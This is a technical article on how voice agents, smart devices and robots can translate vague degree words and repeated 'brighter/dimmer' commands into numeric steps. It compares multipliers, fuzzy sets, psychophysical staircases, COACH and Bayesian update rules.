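People often add a word such as "slightly" or "much", and the usual way to handle it goes back to the psychologist Norman Cliff. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some words multiply the psychological value of others, and found support for this in ratings from an earlier study. Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, developed the idea. Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, give his formula as

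rating = c · s + K,

where s is the adjective's distance from neutral, c is the adverb's multiplier and K corrects for where the rating scale puts its zero. Participants rated phrases such as "extremely lovable" from unfavourable to favourable. Across 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives the formula predicted the ratings very closely, although K varied slightly with the adjective. It also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" has a value near zero, and multiplying zero changes nothing.

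Cliff's participants judged how favourable a phrase sounded, so applying the formula to a lamp is an extrapolation. The neutral point for a command is no change, so the multiplier should apply to the step, not to the current value. If "slightly" has a multiplier of 0.5 and the plain step is 10, "slightly brighter" should take the lamp from 40 to 45. Multiplying the current value would dim it to 20.

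For the other two rules, the easiest approach is to let a multiplier of c have the same effect as c plain commands in a row. The formulas for "brighter" become

- proportional: x′ = x(1 + p)^c
- remaining-room: x′ = 100 − (100 − x)(1 − r)^c.

If "much" has a multiplier of 2, the agent applies the step twice, so "much brighter" at 40 gives 62.5 under the proportional rule and about 66 under the remaining-room rule. Compounding the steps keeps strong words from producing absurd results. With a multiplier of 4, "dimmer" under the proportional rule takes the lamp from 40 to about 16, whereas subtracting 25 percent of the starting level four times would turn it off.

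A degree word might instead add to the plain step or subtract from it. *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers* (Nouwen, 2024) describes theories on which someone is "terribly tall" if their height exceeds the usual threshold for "tall" by some amount. Suppose "slightly" subtracts 5 points from the plain step. If the plain step is 10, the result is 5, the same as with a multiplier of 0.5. If the plain step is 2, the result is −3, so "slightly brighter" makes the lamp dimmer. A positive multiplier can't reverse the direction, which is a practical reason to prefer it whichever theory of English is right.

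Choosing the multipliers is harder. Bennett and Goodman asked 29 people to estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described as "expensive" with one of 40 intensifiers, such as "very" or "phenomenally". People gave higher estimates for longer and rarer intensifiers, with each extra syllable adding about 9 percent on average. But word length and rarity explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in estimates. Including differences between people and between objects raised this to 72 percent. A developer could use length and rarity to guess the strength of an unfamiliar word, but shouldn't expect much precision.

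A word's origin is another clue to the size of a step. Nouwen finds that adverbs from negative adjectives, such as "terribly" and "horribly", tend to express a high degree, and those from positive ones, such as "pretty" and "fairly", a moderate degree. Exceptions include "amazingly".

People also vary widely in the values they give to expressions of probability and to the labels on questionnaire scales, as Hancock and Volante found in *Quantifying the qualities of language*. Nouwen, in *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification*, points to several experiments in which each participant judged only one version of a phrase and intensifiers seemed to have no effect. People may need to see "very" next to "extremely" before the difference matters to them. If so, the exact multipliers matter less than their order. Someone who has just heard the result of "louder" will expect "a bit louder"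 to do less and "much louder" to do more.

Even the smallest multiplier has to produce a noticeable change. With a proportional step of 25 percent, a multiplier of 0.5 gives a change of about 12 percent, just above the 10 percent minimum that the person in the example can notice. A multiplier of 0.25 gives about 6 percent, which they would miss.

### How far a robot goes for "a little"

Hersh and Caramazza thought vague words should be represented by *fuzzy sets* rather than single numbers. In a fuzzy set, something can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1, so a movement of 20 cm might count as "a little" to degree 0.9 and one of 60 cm to degree 0.3. They had people judge whether phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large" applied to squares of different sizes, and fuzzy sets described the group's answers well. When they analysed people individually, one participant's more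 idiomatic use of the phrases fitted less well.

Robotics researchers adopted fuzzy sets because a robot can turn these degrees into a definite movement. In *Control of redundant manipulators by fuzzy linguistic commands*, Pulasinghe, Watanabe and colleagues used them to control a seven-jointed arm by voice in an assembly task, with separate kinds of command for starting, modifying and repeating an action. *Methodology for Coping with Uncertain Information Contained in Natural Language Instructions* applies fuzzy logic to speed in commands such as "go very fast". In *Understanding user commands by evaluating fuzzy linguistic information based on visual attention*, Jayasekara, Watanabe and Izumi (2009) made the distance for "very little" depend on the arrangement of nearby objects.

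*Enhancing Interpretation of Ambiguous Voice Instructions* (Muthugala, Srimal and Jayasekara, 2017) describes one such system, a home robot that accepts commands like "move little forward" and "move far left". The robot first rates how large the free space is relative to the room. A set of rules combines this rating with the word "little", "medium" or "far" to give an output between "very small" and "very large". The robot then converts this output into centimetres by scaling it to the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path.

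In practice this comes close to a remaining-room step, with a different share for each word. In three of the reported trials, the robot received "medium" with 272, 72 and 275 cm available and moved 181, 48 and 183 cm, about two thirds each time. For "far" it moved 29 cm out of 33 and 199 cm out of 252, or 88 and 79 percent. Muthugala and colleagues justify the scaling with the example of a person facing a wall. Told to "move little forward", the person might go 1 to 1.5 metres if the wall is 5 metres away, but only 20 to 30 cm if it is 1 metre away, which is 20 to 30 percent of the gap in both cases. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, so they aren't evidence of how people behave.

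The robot also has to decide how much room it has to move. With an obstacle 33 cm ahead, it moved only 29 cm when told to "move far forward", although the user may have wanted it to go around the obstacle. Muthugala and colleagues let users point as they spoke. If someone pointed more than 1.5 times as far as the obstacle, the robot measured the room to the next obstruction instead. If they pointed less than 0.75 times as far, it measured to a nearer object off to the side. When the user pointed past the obstacle at 33 cm, the robot took the available room to be 252 cm and moved 199 cm.

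Five graduate students steered the robot to marked goals in ten room layouts. Pointing reduced the number of commands in eight layouts and made no difference in the two where it was unnecessary. The students rated the robot's interpretation 8.0 out of 10 with pointing and 6.4 without. Both versions scaled distances in the same way, so the study doesn't show that "medium" means two thirds of the way to the wall.

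A robot that adjusts its speed or force against someone's body needs a different rule, because it has no wall to measure its distance from. Wang and colleagues double or halve the value on a plain command, after finding that people could tell the difference.

### What device interfaces pass on

A smart lamp or speaker often receives the command from a voice assistant, so it can only use what the assistant passes on. Google's relative brightness command can contain a vague weight or an exact percentage, and either can cause problems. For example, a weight of 0 has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the person wanted more light or less. The device should treat it as no change and log it.

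An exact percentage can also be ambiguous. If a lamp is at 40 and someone says "Brighten my light by 20%", adding 20 points gives 60, while raising the light by a fifth gives 48. Google describes the field as the percentage of brightness to change, which fits either interpretation. The device maker has to choose one and should use it consistently, because a tester who starts at 80 would get 100 or 96 and could easily miss the difference.

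The device maker has to turn the weights into multipliers to use them. If a weight of 2 stands for a plain "brighter", dividing the weights from 1 to 5 by 2 gives multipliers from 0.5 to 2.5. With a fixed step of 10, the five weights move the lamp by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points. The documentation doesn't give a weight for a plain "brighter", so the device maker should check which weight the assistant sends.

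Amazon's command to adjust a speaker's volume always contains a whole number from −100 to 100 and a field called *volumeDefault*, which is false if the user gave an amount and true if they didn't. When it is true, the speaker can replace Amazon's number with a step that suits its own volume scale. Otherwise, it should use Amazon's number.

The flag doesn't record degree words. "A bit louder" and "much louder" both count as commands without an amount, so only the number can distinguish them. A speaker that always replaces that number with its own step would respond to both the same way.

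An assistant can avoid sending relative commands to the device. *Relative Color Commands for Smart Lights and Color Interrogatives for Smart Lights* (Kincy, 2018) describes an assistant that handles "a touch redder" by reading the light's current colour, working out a target colour and sending that. Repeating a message that sets a target does no harm, whereas an "up by 10" delivered twice would take a lamp from 40 to 60 instead of 50. This method doesn't work for a light that can't report its current state.

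Showing the person the number the agent chose also helps. *Sentifiers* (Setlur and Kumar, 2020) describes a data tool that interprets vague words such as "unsafe" as a numeric range and displays the range with a slider. Ten people tried it, and 69 percent of their interactions with the displayed interpretation changed a range. People did use the slider, though the figure doesn't measure how often the tool's first guess was wrong.

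### When a language model chooses the number

Many agents now let a language model decide how large a step to take. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, does this. In each of 6,620 runs, the model decided what percentage of architects' time should go to innovation. The time was divided among three activities, whose shares had to add up to 100 percent.

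Tabach used ten words, ranked from weak to strong: "slightly" and "marginally"; "somewhat" and "mildly"; "moderately"; "considerably" and "substantially"; "significantly"; "drastically" and "dramatically". The prompts used one of these words to ask for more time on innovation, either with no starting value or with the current percentage, which was one of ten values from 0 to 89. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The model correctly set the exact percentages requested in a few other prompts, so any problem with the vague words came from choosing the number, not from setting it.

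Without a starting value, the ten words produced only five different medians at the lower temperature. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50 percent in every run. "Moderately" gave 45 percent, less than the four weaker words, perhaps because the model treated it as a request for restraint. The stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70 percent. The answers broadly followed Tabach's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect match. Tabach suggests that 50 percent was a way of hedging. It may instead have been the model's default answer to any request for an increase, but no prompt tested this by leaving out the degree word.

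When the prompt gave a starting value, that value accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the ranked answers, compared with 8 percent for the word. (These figures come from separate tests, so they aren't shares of one total.) The comparison exaggerates how much the starting value outweighs the word, because Tabach measured the final percentage rather than the change. If an agent always added 5 points for "slightly" and 15 for "drastically", the word alone would determine the size of each step, but the final values would still depend mostly on where the agent started.

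The changes themselves are better evidence. When the allocation started at 0 or 5 percent, the stronger words raised it about 40 points more than the weaker ones. The gap was 5 points when it started at 50 percent, and there was no gap at 75 percent, where the median result was 80 percent for all ten words. Smaller steps near the top are reasonable, and a remaining-room rule would also produce them, but under that rule "drastically" would still raise the allocation more than "slightly".

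At a starting value of 89 percent, the five weakest words always produced a small increase, but some of the stronger ones stopped working. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, and "dramatically" produced none in 29. The model acknowledged the request but left the setting alone, usually pointing out that the percentages had to add up to 100. "Drastically" had no effect only twice and otherwise raised the allocation to a median of 91.2 percent, close to the highest value available. The model may have interpreted it as "as much as possible", which it could still do.

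A higher temperature didn't fix this. The answers varied more, but there were still only six different medians, and 103 of the 300 runs at 89 percent ended without a change, compared with 121 before. The simulated business's median result also differed by about $250,000 between "moderately" and the two strongest words, although the dollar amounts mean little outside the simulation.

Tabach tested one small model on one artificial task, and only with increases, so the model might respond differently to "slightly decrease". Tabach chose the ranking of the words, and no people did the same task, so it isn't clear that people would separate "slightly" from "somewhat" either. Tabach planned to test people and models from other companies. Larger and newer models may well do better, so a developer should run the test on the model they intend to use instead of assuming that it shares Haiku's faults.

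It may be safer to have the model identify only the quantity, the direction and the degree word, and to have ordinary code look up the multiplier and calculate the step. For the 75 percent allocation, where Haiku treated all ten words alike, a remaining-room share of 20 percent and multipliers of 0.5, 2 and 3 give 77.6 percent for "slightly", 84 for "significantly" and 87.2 for "drastically". Stronger words now produce larger steps at every starting value, and the code can't silently leave the value unchanged. The drawback is that the developer has to choose a rule and a plain step for each quantity, while a language model can make a passable guess about one it has never seen.

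The developer should test either design at low, middle and high starting values, in both directions, with both the plain command and the degree words. They should look for commands that move the quantity the wrong way, stronger words that produce a smaller change than weaker ones, and requests that get a polite reply but no change.

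## Adjusting one quantity over several commands

The person will often ask for another change whatever step the agent takes first, so the agent needs an *update rule*, a procedure for turning each new command into the next value. We can compare these rules using the lamp from the earlier example. It starts at 40, the hidden target is 67, and the person accepts anything from 65 to 69.

### Four simple rules

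Two of the rules are the fixed step of 10 and the proportional step of 25 percent from the previous section. The other two also take earlier commands into account:

- **Halving on reversal.** Start with a step of 10. If the new command reverses the previous one, halve the step. Then move by the step.
- **Interval halving.** Start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 100. On "brighter", raise the lower bound to the current value. On "dimmer", bring the upper bound down to it. Then move to the midpoint between the bounds.

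| Rule | Path from 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 50, 60, 70, 60, 70, … | never settles |
| Proportional step | 50, 62.5, 78.1, 62.5, 78.1, … | never settles |
| Halving on reversal | 50, 60, 70, 65 | settles after 4 commands |
| Interval halving | 70, 55, 62.5, 66.25 | settles after 4 commands |

With the first two rules, the lamp can go back and forth across the acceptable range until the person gives up. A developer can easily miss this fault because it depends on where the lamp starts. From 35, for example, fixed steps of 10 give 45, 55 and 65, and the person is satisfied. Half of the whole-number starting points below the range lead to a cycle, so a test needs several starting points.

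Halving the step at each reversal ends the cycle. After two reversals the step is 2.5, which is too small to jump over a range 4 points wide. The step should shrink only on a reversal, because if the agent halved it after every command, the steps would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. These never add up to more than 20, so the lamp would never get past 60.

Interval halving takes the same number of commands here, but its first jump is 30 points, whose size depends on the scale rather than on anything the person said. If the scale ran to 1,000, the first "brighter" would take the lamp from 40 to 520. A jump that large may be tolerable for a lamp, but not for a robot arm near someone's face.

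### What perception experiments add

Researchers who study perception have used rules like these for decades. *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics* (Cornsweet, 1962) describes how to find the faintest click a person can hear. The experimenter plays a click, asks whether the person heard it, and makes the next click quieter after a "yes" or louder after a "no". This is called a *staircase procedure* because a plot of the clicks' loudness looks like a staircase. "Yes" corresponds to "dimmer", "no" to "brighter", and the hearing threshold to the hidden target.

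A developer can use Cornsweet's advice to check step size in a log. The steps are too large if the answers simply alternate, and too small if the same answer comes so many times in a row that each is easy to predict from the one before. He recommends a step that produces no more than two to four identical answers before a reversal. The lamp's three "brighter" commands followed by "dimmer" fit this pattern.

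An agent can also get a good estimate from a cycle. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, recommends averaging the peaks and valleys of the staircase. With fixed steps, the lamp's first peak is 70 and its first valley is 60. If the agent moves to their average, 65, when it hears "brighter" at 60, the lamp settles after five commands. With the proportional step, however, the average is 70.3, just above the acceptable range.

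Staircase researchers usually reduce the step more slowly than the lamp rule does. Levitt reports that halving it only once, preferably after the third run of steps in one direction, works almost as well as the best known schedule if the experimenter has a rough idea of the threshold. Kaernbach (2009), in a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, describes halving it after the second and fourth reversals and continuing for up to 16 reversals. They wait because answers near a threshold are unreliable, so an early reversal may be a fluke. But someone who wants to read won't sit through 16 reversals, so a lamp has to give more weight to an early reversal and have some way to recover if it was a mistake.

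Halving the step after every command can leave the agent short of the target, because the sum of the steps is limited. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, reviews a method by Robbins and Monro in which the step after the nth answer is proportional to 1/n. These steps also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so the procedure can still reach a distant threshold. Steps of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on bring the lamp to 65.9 after seven commands. In a later version by Kesten, after the first two trials, the step changes only when the answer reverses. With this rule, the lamp goes to 50, 55, 60 and 65 in four commands.

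None of these rules lets the step grow again, which is a problem if the first step was far too small or an early reversal was a mistake. A procedure called PEST (parameter estimation by sequential testing) does allow it. Findlay (1978), in *Estimates on probability functions*, shows that an agent can carry out its stepping rule by storing a single number n:

step = I / 2ⁿ,

where I is the first step. Each reversal adds 1 to n, which halves the step. The second step in the same direction stays the same size. From the fourth onwards, each one subtracts 1 from n, which doubles the step. The third doubles too, unless the step just before the last reversal was itself the result of doubling.

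If the lamp's first step is only 2, halving on reversal would need 13 commands to reach 66. PEST's stepping rule takes the lamp to 42, 44, 48, 56, 72, 64 and 68, which is 7 commands. Growing the step is somewhat slower when the first step is already reasonable. With a first step of 10, the lamp goes to 50, 60, 80, 70, 60 and 65, which is 6 commands instead of 4. Protopapas, on the same mailing list as Kaernbach, describes a milder version that subtracts one reversal from the count when there are too many identical answers in a row.

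The comparison with perception experiments is limited because an experimenter wants an accurate estimate and can ask for 20 or 30 answers, including some about clicks that nobody would want to hear. A lamp's user sees every intermediate value and wants a comfortable light after a few commands.

### COACH, line by line

COACH (corrective advice communicated by humans) is a robot-learning method that Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar proposed in 2015. It also adjusts the step, but does so by predicting the person's next command. The step is large if the agent confidently expects "brighter" and hears it, and small if recent commands have conflicted.

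Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, print the algorithm. It normally learns a whole *policy*, a rule giving the right action for every situation. For a lamp used in one situation, the policy is a single number, the brightness x, and the algorithm reduces to this:

1. Choose an error size e and a learning rate β. Set the prediction H to 0.
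2. Show the current brightness x and wait for a command h, which is +1 for "brighter", −1 for "dimmer" and 0 for silence.
3. If h is 0, change nothing.
4. Otherwise update the prediction: H ← H + β(h − H).
5. Set the scale of the step to the size of the prediction, ignoring its sign: α = |H|.
6. Change the brightness: x ← x + α · h · e.

Line 4 moves the prediction H a fraction β of the way towards the latest command. With β = 0.3 and e = 10, the first "brighter" moves H from 0 to 0.3, so the step is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

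| Command | Prediction H after the command | Change | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brighter" | 0.30 | +3.0 | 43.0 |
| "brighter" | 0.51 | +5.1 | 48.1 |
| "brighter" | 0.66 | +6.6 | 54.7 |
| "brighter" | 0.76 | +7.6 | 62.3 |
| "brighter" | 0.83 | +8.3 | 70.6 |
| "dimmer" | 0.28 | −2.8 | 67.8 |

After k "brighter" commands in a row, H is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, so the step grows with each repetition but never exceeds 10 points. A "dimmer" after five of these commands lowers H from 0.83 to 0.28, which shrinks the step. The smaller step suits someone who has gone slightly past the value they wanted and is now fine-tuning.

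The order of the lines matters. If a programmer calculates the step from the old prediction and updates H afterwards, the first "brighter" does nothing, because H is still 0. The first "dimmer" after a run of "brighter" commands then gets a large step instead of a small one. A test with a single command from a fresh start will catch this mistake.

### When a small first retreat is wrong

The small retreat suits a person who wants a value close to the current one. Suppose instead that the lamp is at 70.6 when the person stops reading and wants 50 to watch a film. Five "dimmer" commands take it to 67.8, 66.7, 63.0, 57.4 and 50.5. The second command moves the lamp by only about 1 point, less than the first did, even though the person has just repeated the request. This is because H is crossing zero from positive to negative, and line 5 ignores its sign.

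A short run of commands causes the same problem sooner. If the person says "brighter" twice and then "dimmer", H falls from 0.51 to 0.06 and the lamp dims by 0.6 points, which nobody would notice. The person will probably think the lamp didn't register the last command.

Small retreats are also wrong when the last increase did harm. If the numbers in the table were the force of a massage robot, the first "less" would undo only a third of the last increase. When a quantity can hurt someone, the first retreat should undo at least all of the last increase.

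*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) describes COACH with a constant added to the scale, α = |H| + c, so that the step can't shrink to nothing. With c = 0.2, the lamp goes to 45, 52.1, 60.7, 70.3 and 65.9, using one command fewer than before. The first "dimmer" after two "brighter" commands moves it 2.6 points instead of 0.6.

The lamp's version of COACH keeps one prediction for all brightness levels, so it treats "brighter" at 40 and "dimmer" at 70 as conflicting, although both fit a target of 67. Wout and colleagues address this deeper weakness with their own method, which makes the prediction depend on the action as well as the situation. The method bases the step size on how uncertain the agent is about its policy and about the person's feedback, so early corrections make larger changes than later ones. They report that in tests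 on standard simulated control tasks, with both simulated and human teachers, it learned faster than COACH, performed better in the end and coped better with mistaken feedback.

An agent can also use earlier commands by storing them. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) replaces the prediction H with a memory of past corrections, which the agent repeatedly trains on. In simulated pole balancing and car racing, an agent with this memory and a simulated teacher who was wrong 20 percent of the time learned more than an agent with a perfect teacher but no memory.

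Their memory, though, holds the value that each correction suggested at the time, such as "at 40, go to 50". On the lamp, with an error size of 10, it would store 50, 60, 70 and 60 for three "brighter" commands and a "dimmer". These average 60, which is too dim because the early suggestions were only steps along the way. Wout and colleagues ran into a similar problem, since keeping the old action in the training data pulls the new one back towards it. It is safer to store what each command implies about the target. The first "brighter" implies that the target is above 40, which is still true when the lamp has reached 66 and "go to 50" is out of date.

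### Estimating the target with probabilities

Interval halving already stores this kind of information, but it treats every command as certain. Suppose the person's first command is "brighter" and the agent mishears it as "dimmer". The upper bound drops to 40 and the lamp goes to 20. The person then keeps saying "brighter", and the lamp goes to 30, 35, 37.5 and 38.75. The lamp never gets above 40, because the rule never moves a bound back.

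Tyrrell and Owens (1988), in *A rapid technique to assess the resting states of the eyes*, faced a similar problem with a target that moved. They were measuring the distance at which people's eyes focus when there is nothing to look at, and this distance drifts during a test. Their *modified binary search* stores the last three values of each bound. After two identical answers in a row, it tests the opposite bound again. If the answer shows that this bound is wrong, the search restores the previous one.

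After the misheard command, the person says "brighter" twice, at 20 and at 30, so the agent tests the upper bound by moving the lamp to 40. The person says "brighter" again. The agent restores the old upper bound of 100 and moves to 65, the midpoint between 30 and 100, and the person is satisfied. This version skips the test when the bound is the end of the scale. When nothing has gone wrong, the test adds a command. The lamp then goes to 70, 55, 62.5, 70 and 66.25, and the person may wonder why it went back to 70.

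Tyrrell and Owens also ran simulations in which 10 percent of answers were wrong. The errors widened the range of uncertainty around the final estimate by 48 percent for their method and by 372 percent for a staircase that halved its step on every reversal. They explain that a wrong answer usually creates a false reversal, which shrinks the step while the target is still far away. The same thing happens with the lamp if the agent mishears the first command. Halving on reversal then gives 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65, which takes 8 commands instead of 4. Treutwein objects that the modified search relies on rules of thumb that have no proof. Tyrrell and Owens were also testing their own method, and their simulated target barely moved compared with the scale.

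A Bayesian rule handles mistakes in a more principled way. It gives each possible target t a probability p(t) and assumes that any command has some chance ε of pointing the wrong way, because the person misspoke or the agent misheard. If the lamp is at x, the chance of hearing "brighter" is

P("brighter" | t) = 1 − ε if t is above x, and ε if t is below x.

For "dimmer" the two are swapped. Bayes' rule says that the new probability of each t is proportional to its old probability times the chance of the command the agent heard:

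new p(t) ∝ p(t) · P(command | t).

The whole rule takes five steps:

1. Before the first command, give every value from 0 to 100 the same probability.
2. When a command arrives, multiply the probabilities on the side it points to by 1 − ε and those on the other side by ε.
3. Divide all the probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Find the median, the value with half of the probability on each side.
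5. Move towards the median, but by no more than 10 points.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the lamp is at 40 when the user first says "brighter". Before the command, 60 percent of the probability lies above 40 and 40 percent below. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the probability that the target is above 40 rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or 93 percent. The median is now 67.8, but the cap in step 5 limits the lamp to 50. The lamp moves to 50, 60, 70 and then 66, where it settles after four commands.

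The median is a good target because the agent expects "brighter" and "dimmer" to be about equally likely there, so it learns a lot from either one. With the cap, the agent gives up some of this information to avoid startling the person. With no cap and ε = 0, the rule becomes interval halving.

The benefit of allowing for errors appears when the agent mishears the first command:

| Lamp at | Agent hears | Probability that the target is above 40 | Next value |
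|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | "dimmer" (misheard) | 14% | 30 |
| 30 | "brighter" | 33% | 36.7 |
| 36.7 | "brighter" | 60% | 46.7 |
| 46.7 | "brighter" | 92% | 56.7 |
| 56.7 | "brighter" | 99% | 66.7 |

The lamp settles after five commands, only one more than without the mistake. Interval halving can't recover from the mistake because it sets the probability above 40 to zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero.

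The developer has to choose ε, ideally from the rate at which the speech recogniser confuses the two words in tests. Setting it too low brings back some of the problem with interval halving. With ε = 0.01, the lamp in the same example goes from 30 to 35.2, 37.9, 39.2 and 39.9 before it passes 40. If ε is too high, the agent learns little from each command and is slow to narrow down the target, and at 0.5 it would learn nothing.

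A single value of ε is a simplification, since people are less consistent near their target than far from it. A common alternative, which Findlay used to simulate answers, is a smooth curve:

P("brighter" | t) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − t)/s)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and s says how gradually the person's answers change. With s = 2, someone says "brighter" 92 percent of the time when the lamp is 5 points too dim, but only 62 percent of the time when it is 1 point too dim. This curve treats a stray "dimmer" far below the target as nearly impossible, so a developer should mix in a small constant error rate for misheard words.

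The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a fan in the room makes the recogniser output "dimmer" every time, the agent will become more confident in the wrong direction with each command. A person's successive answers also depend on one another. Cornsweet notes that someone who has said "no" four times in a row approaches the next trial with a different attitude. A user who has said "brighter" four times may likewise settle for less than they wanted, or become annoyed and ask for too much.

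A more serious assumption is that a user becomes steadily less likely to say "brighter" as the lamp gets brighter. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated what happens when this kind of assumption fails. Their example is depth perception, which gets worse when the difference between the two eyes' images is either too small or too large. Methods that assumed steady improvement had a median error of more than 4,000 percent, and running 120 trials didn't help. Once the methods allowed for a decline, the median error fell below 5 percent.

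A person reading a glossy page under a lamp might say "I can't read this" when the light is too weak, and again when it is strong enough to cause glare. An agent that interprets both complaints as "brighter" will keep adding light. It should ask which change the person wants, or try a small one and see whether they object, because the complaint alone doesn't show whether to brighten or dim the lamp.

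When the assumption held, the best Bayesian methods in these simulations were 11 times more accurate after 60 trials than testing at levels fixed in advance. But Chopin and colleagues didn't include staircases, and a lamp gets only about five commands, so the comparison doesn't show that the Bayesian rule beats halving on reversal in a short exchange. The main reason to use the Bayesian rule on a lamp is how it handles mistakes.

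### Commands that arrive too early

All these rules assume that the person has seen the result of one command before giving the next. Suppose the lamp is at 57 and takes two seconds to respond. The person says "brighter", and the agent schedules a step of 10, which would bring the lamp to 67. After a second with no change, the person repeats the command. The agent adds another 10, and the lamp goes to 77.

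The person now has to correct a mistake that they seem to have caused. The agent may also have learned something false. If it assumes the person said the second "brighter" while looking at 67, when they were looking at 57, it concludes that the target is probably above 67. Rules that enlarge the step after repeated commands make the overshoot worse. COACH, for example, moves the lamp further on the second "brighter" of a run than on the first.

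To avoid this, the agent should link each command to the value that the person was reacting to:

1. Record when each command arrives and when each change becomes visible.
2. When a new command arrives, look up the value that was showing when the person decided to speak, a little before the words came.
3. If that is the same value that prompted the previous command, treat the new command as a repeat. Acknowledge it, but wait for the first change to appear before taking another step.
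4. Otherwise, update as usual, using the value from step 2 as x.

The second step matters when the quantity changes gradually. When a lamp brightens by 10 points per second, a person who takes 0.8 seconds to react and speak will say "dimmer" at 78 if they object to 70, so "below 70" is a more useful bound than "below 78". COACH has an optional credit assigner for this, which spreads a correction over several recent actions according to how long people tend to take to respond.

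Sometimes people repeat a command quickly because they want a big change, as in "brighter, brighter!" Waiting before taking a second step is still the better default if the delay is short. A person who wants more loses a second or two and can ask again, whereas a person who didn't want the second step has to reverse it.

The agent should respond differently when a command takes a long time to have its full effect. Suppose a room is at 19 °C and someone who wants 21 says "warmer". The agent sets the thermostat to 21. Ten minutes later the room has reached only 19.5, and they say "warmer" twice more. If each of these adds a degree, the room will end up at 23, 2 degrees too warm. The agent should instead say that the room is still heating to 21 and ask whether they want it warmer than that, because silently ignoring the commands would look like a fault.

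### When the target moves

People change their minds, and conditions change. Cornsweet gives the example of someone sitting in the dark, whose eyes gradually come to see fainter lights. The simplest rule, a staircase with a fixed step, has the advantage that it can follow a slow change like this. Levitt warns that reducing the step during a test assumes the threshold stays fixed, and that if it moves, the step may need to grow again.

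In the lamp example, the rules that converge most firmly on 67 are the worst at moving to a new target. Suppose the person now wants 50, with the same tolerance of 2. If halving on reversal has reduced the step to 1.25, getting from 65 to the new range takes 11 "dimmer" commands. Interval halving can't reach that range at all, because its lower bound is 62.5.

The Bayesian rule does better but still gives the old commands too much weight. From 66, it takes five commands, moving to 62.8, 61.0, 59.7, 54.7 and 51.9. If the agent had discarded the old probabilities and started afresh at 66, it would have taken three, moving to 56, 46 and 49.2.

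Starting afresh every time would throw away useful information, so the agent should discount old commands according to how likely it is that the wish has changed. Let λ be that probability. Before processing a new command, the agent mixes the old probabilities with an even spread over the scale:

p(t) ← (1 − λ) · p(t) + λ · (even spread).

λ ranges from 0, where the agent keeps everything, to 1, where it starts again. It might be 0.01 a few seconds after the last command, but should be much higher after an hour's silence, when a different person speaks, or when someone switches on the television. These values are guesses until a developer checks them against logs. λ is too low if the lamp often needs many commands in one direction after a pause, and too high if the lamp makes large moves when the person wanted a small adjustment.

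COACH needs no separate setting to discount old commands, because each new command multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.7 when β is 0.3. Time alone does not reduce these weights, so the prediction does not change during a night without commands. The agent should therefore reset H to 0 at the start of a new session.

### Choosing a rule

The table compares how the rules adjust the lamp. The lamp starts at 40, and the first step or error size is 10 for rules that have one. "Misheard" means that the agent takes the first "brighter" for "dimmer" and hears everything else correctly. The command count includes the misheard one. The largest step comes from the path without the mistake.

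| Rule | Commands | Commands if misheard | Largest step | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | never settles | never settles | 10 | the step is no wider than the acceptable range, or the target keeps drifting |
| Proportional step | never settles | never settles | 15.6 | as above, for quantities that people judge by ratio |
| Halving on reversal | 4 | 8 | 10 | the device is simple and rarely mishears |
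| PEST's stepping rule | 6 | 7 | 20 | the right first step is unknown |
| Interval halving | 4 | never settles | 30 | commands come from buttons and big jumps do no harm |
| Modified binary search | 5 | 4 | 30 | mistakes happen and big jumps do no harm |
| COACH | 6 | 8 | 8.3 | a gentle start matters more than speed |
| Bayesian, moves capped at 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 | mistakes happen and big jumps are unwelcome |

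These counts come from one start and one target, and luck affects some of them. The modified binary search does better with the mistake than without it only because the midpoint between 30 and 100 happens to satisfy this person. Before choosing, a developer should simulate every combination of start and target on the real scale, with and without mistakes, and compare the worst cases as well as the averages.

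For a spoken interface, the capped Bayesian rule is probably the best default. It needs only about a hundred stored numbers and a few lines of code, and the developer can adjust its error rate, cap and discounting separately. Halving the step on reversal is a reasonable substitute on a very simple device, if the step can grow again after three or four identical commands.

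## Inferring the goal when several things change at once

When someone says "brighter" to a lamp, they can only want its brightness changed. A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee can change the cup's height, angle and distance from the person, and a push that changes one of these usually changes the others too. The agent has to estimate the reward weights, which represent how much each feature matters to the person, from corrections that mix intended changes with accidental ones.

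### Learning from a slightly better version

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems whose users respond to a result with a slightly better one. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, they would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. That may not be the best possible order, but it is an improvement. Their basic algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, learns from such improvements:

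1. Start with every weight in the list w at 0.
2. In situation x, show the option y with the highest score w · φ(x, y), where φ lists the option's features.
3. Receive the user's improved option ȳ.
4. Update the weights: w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

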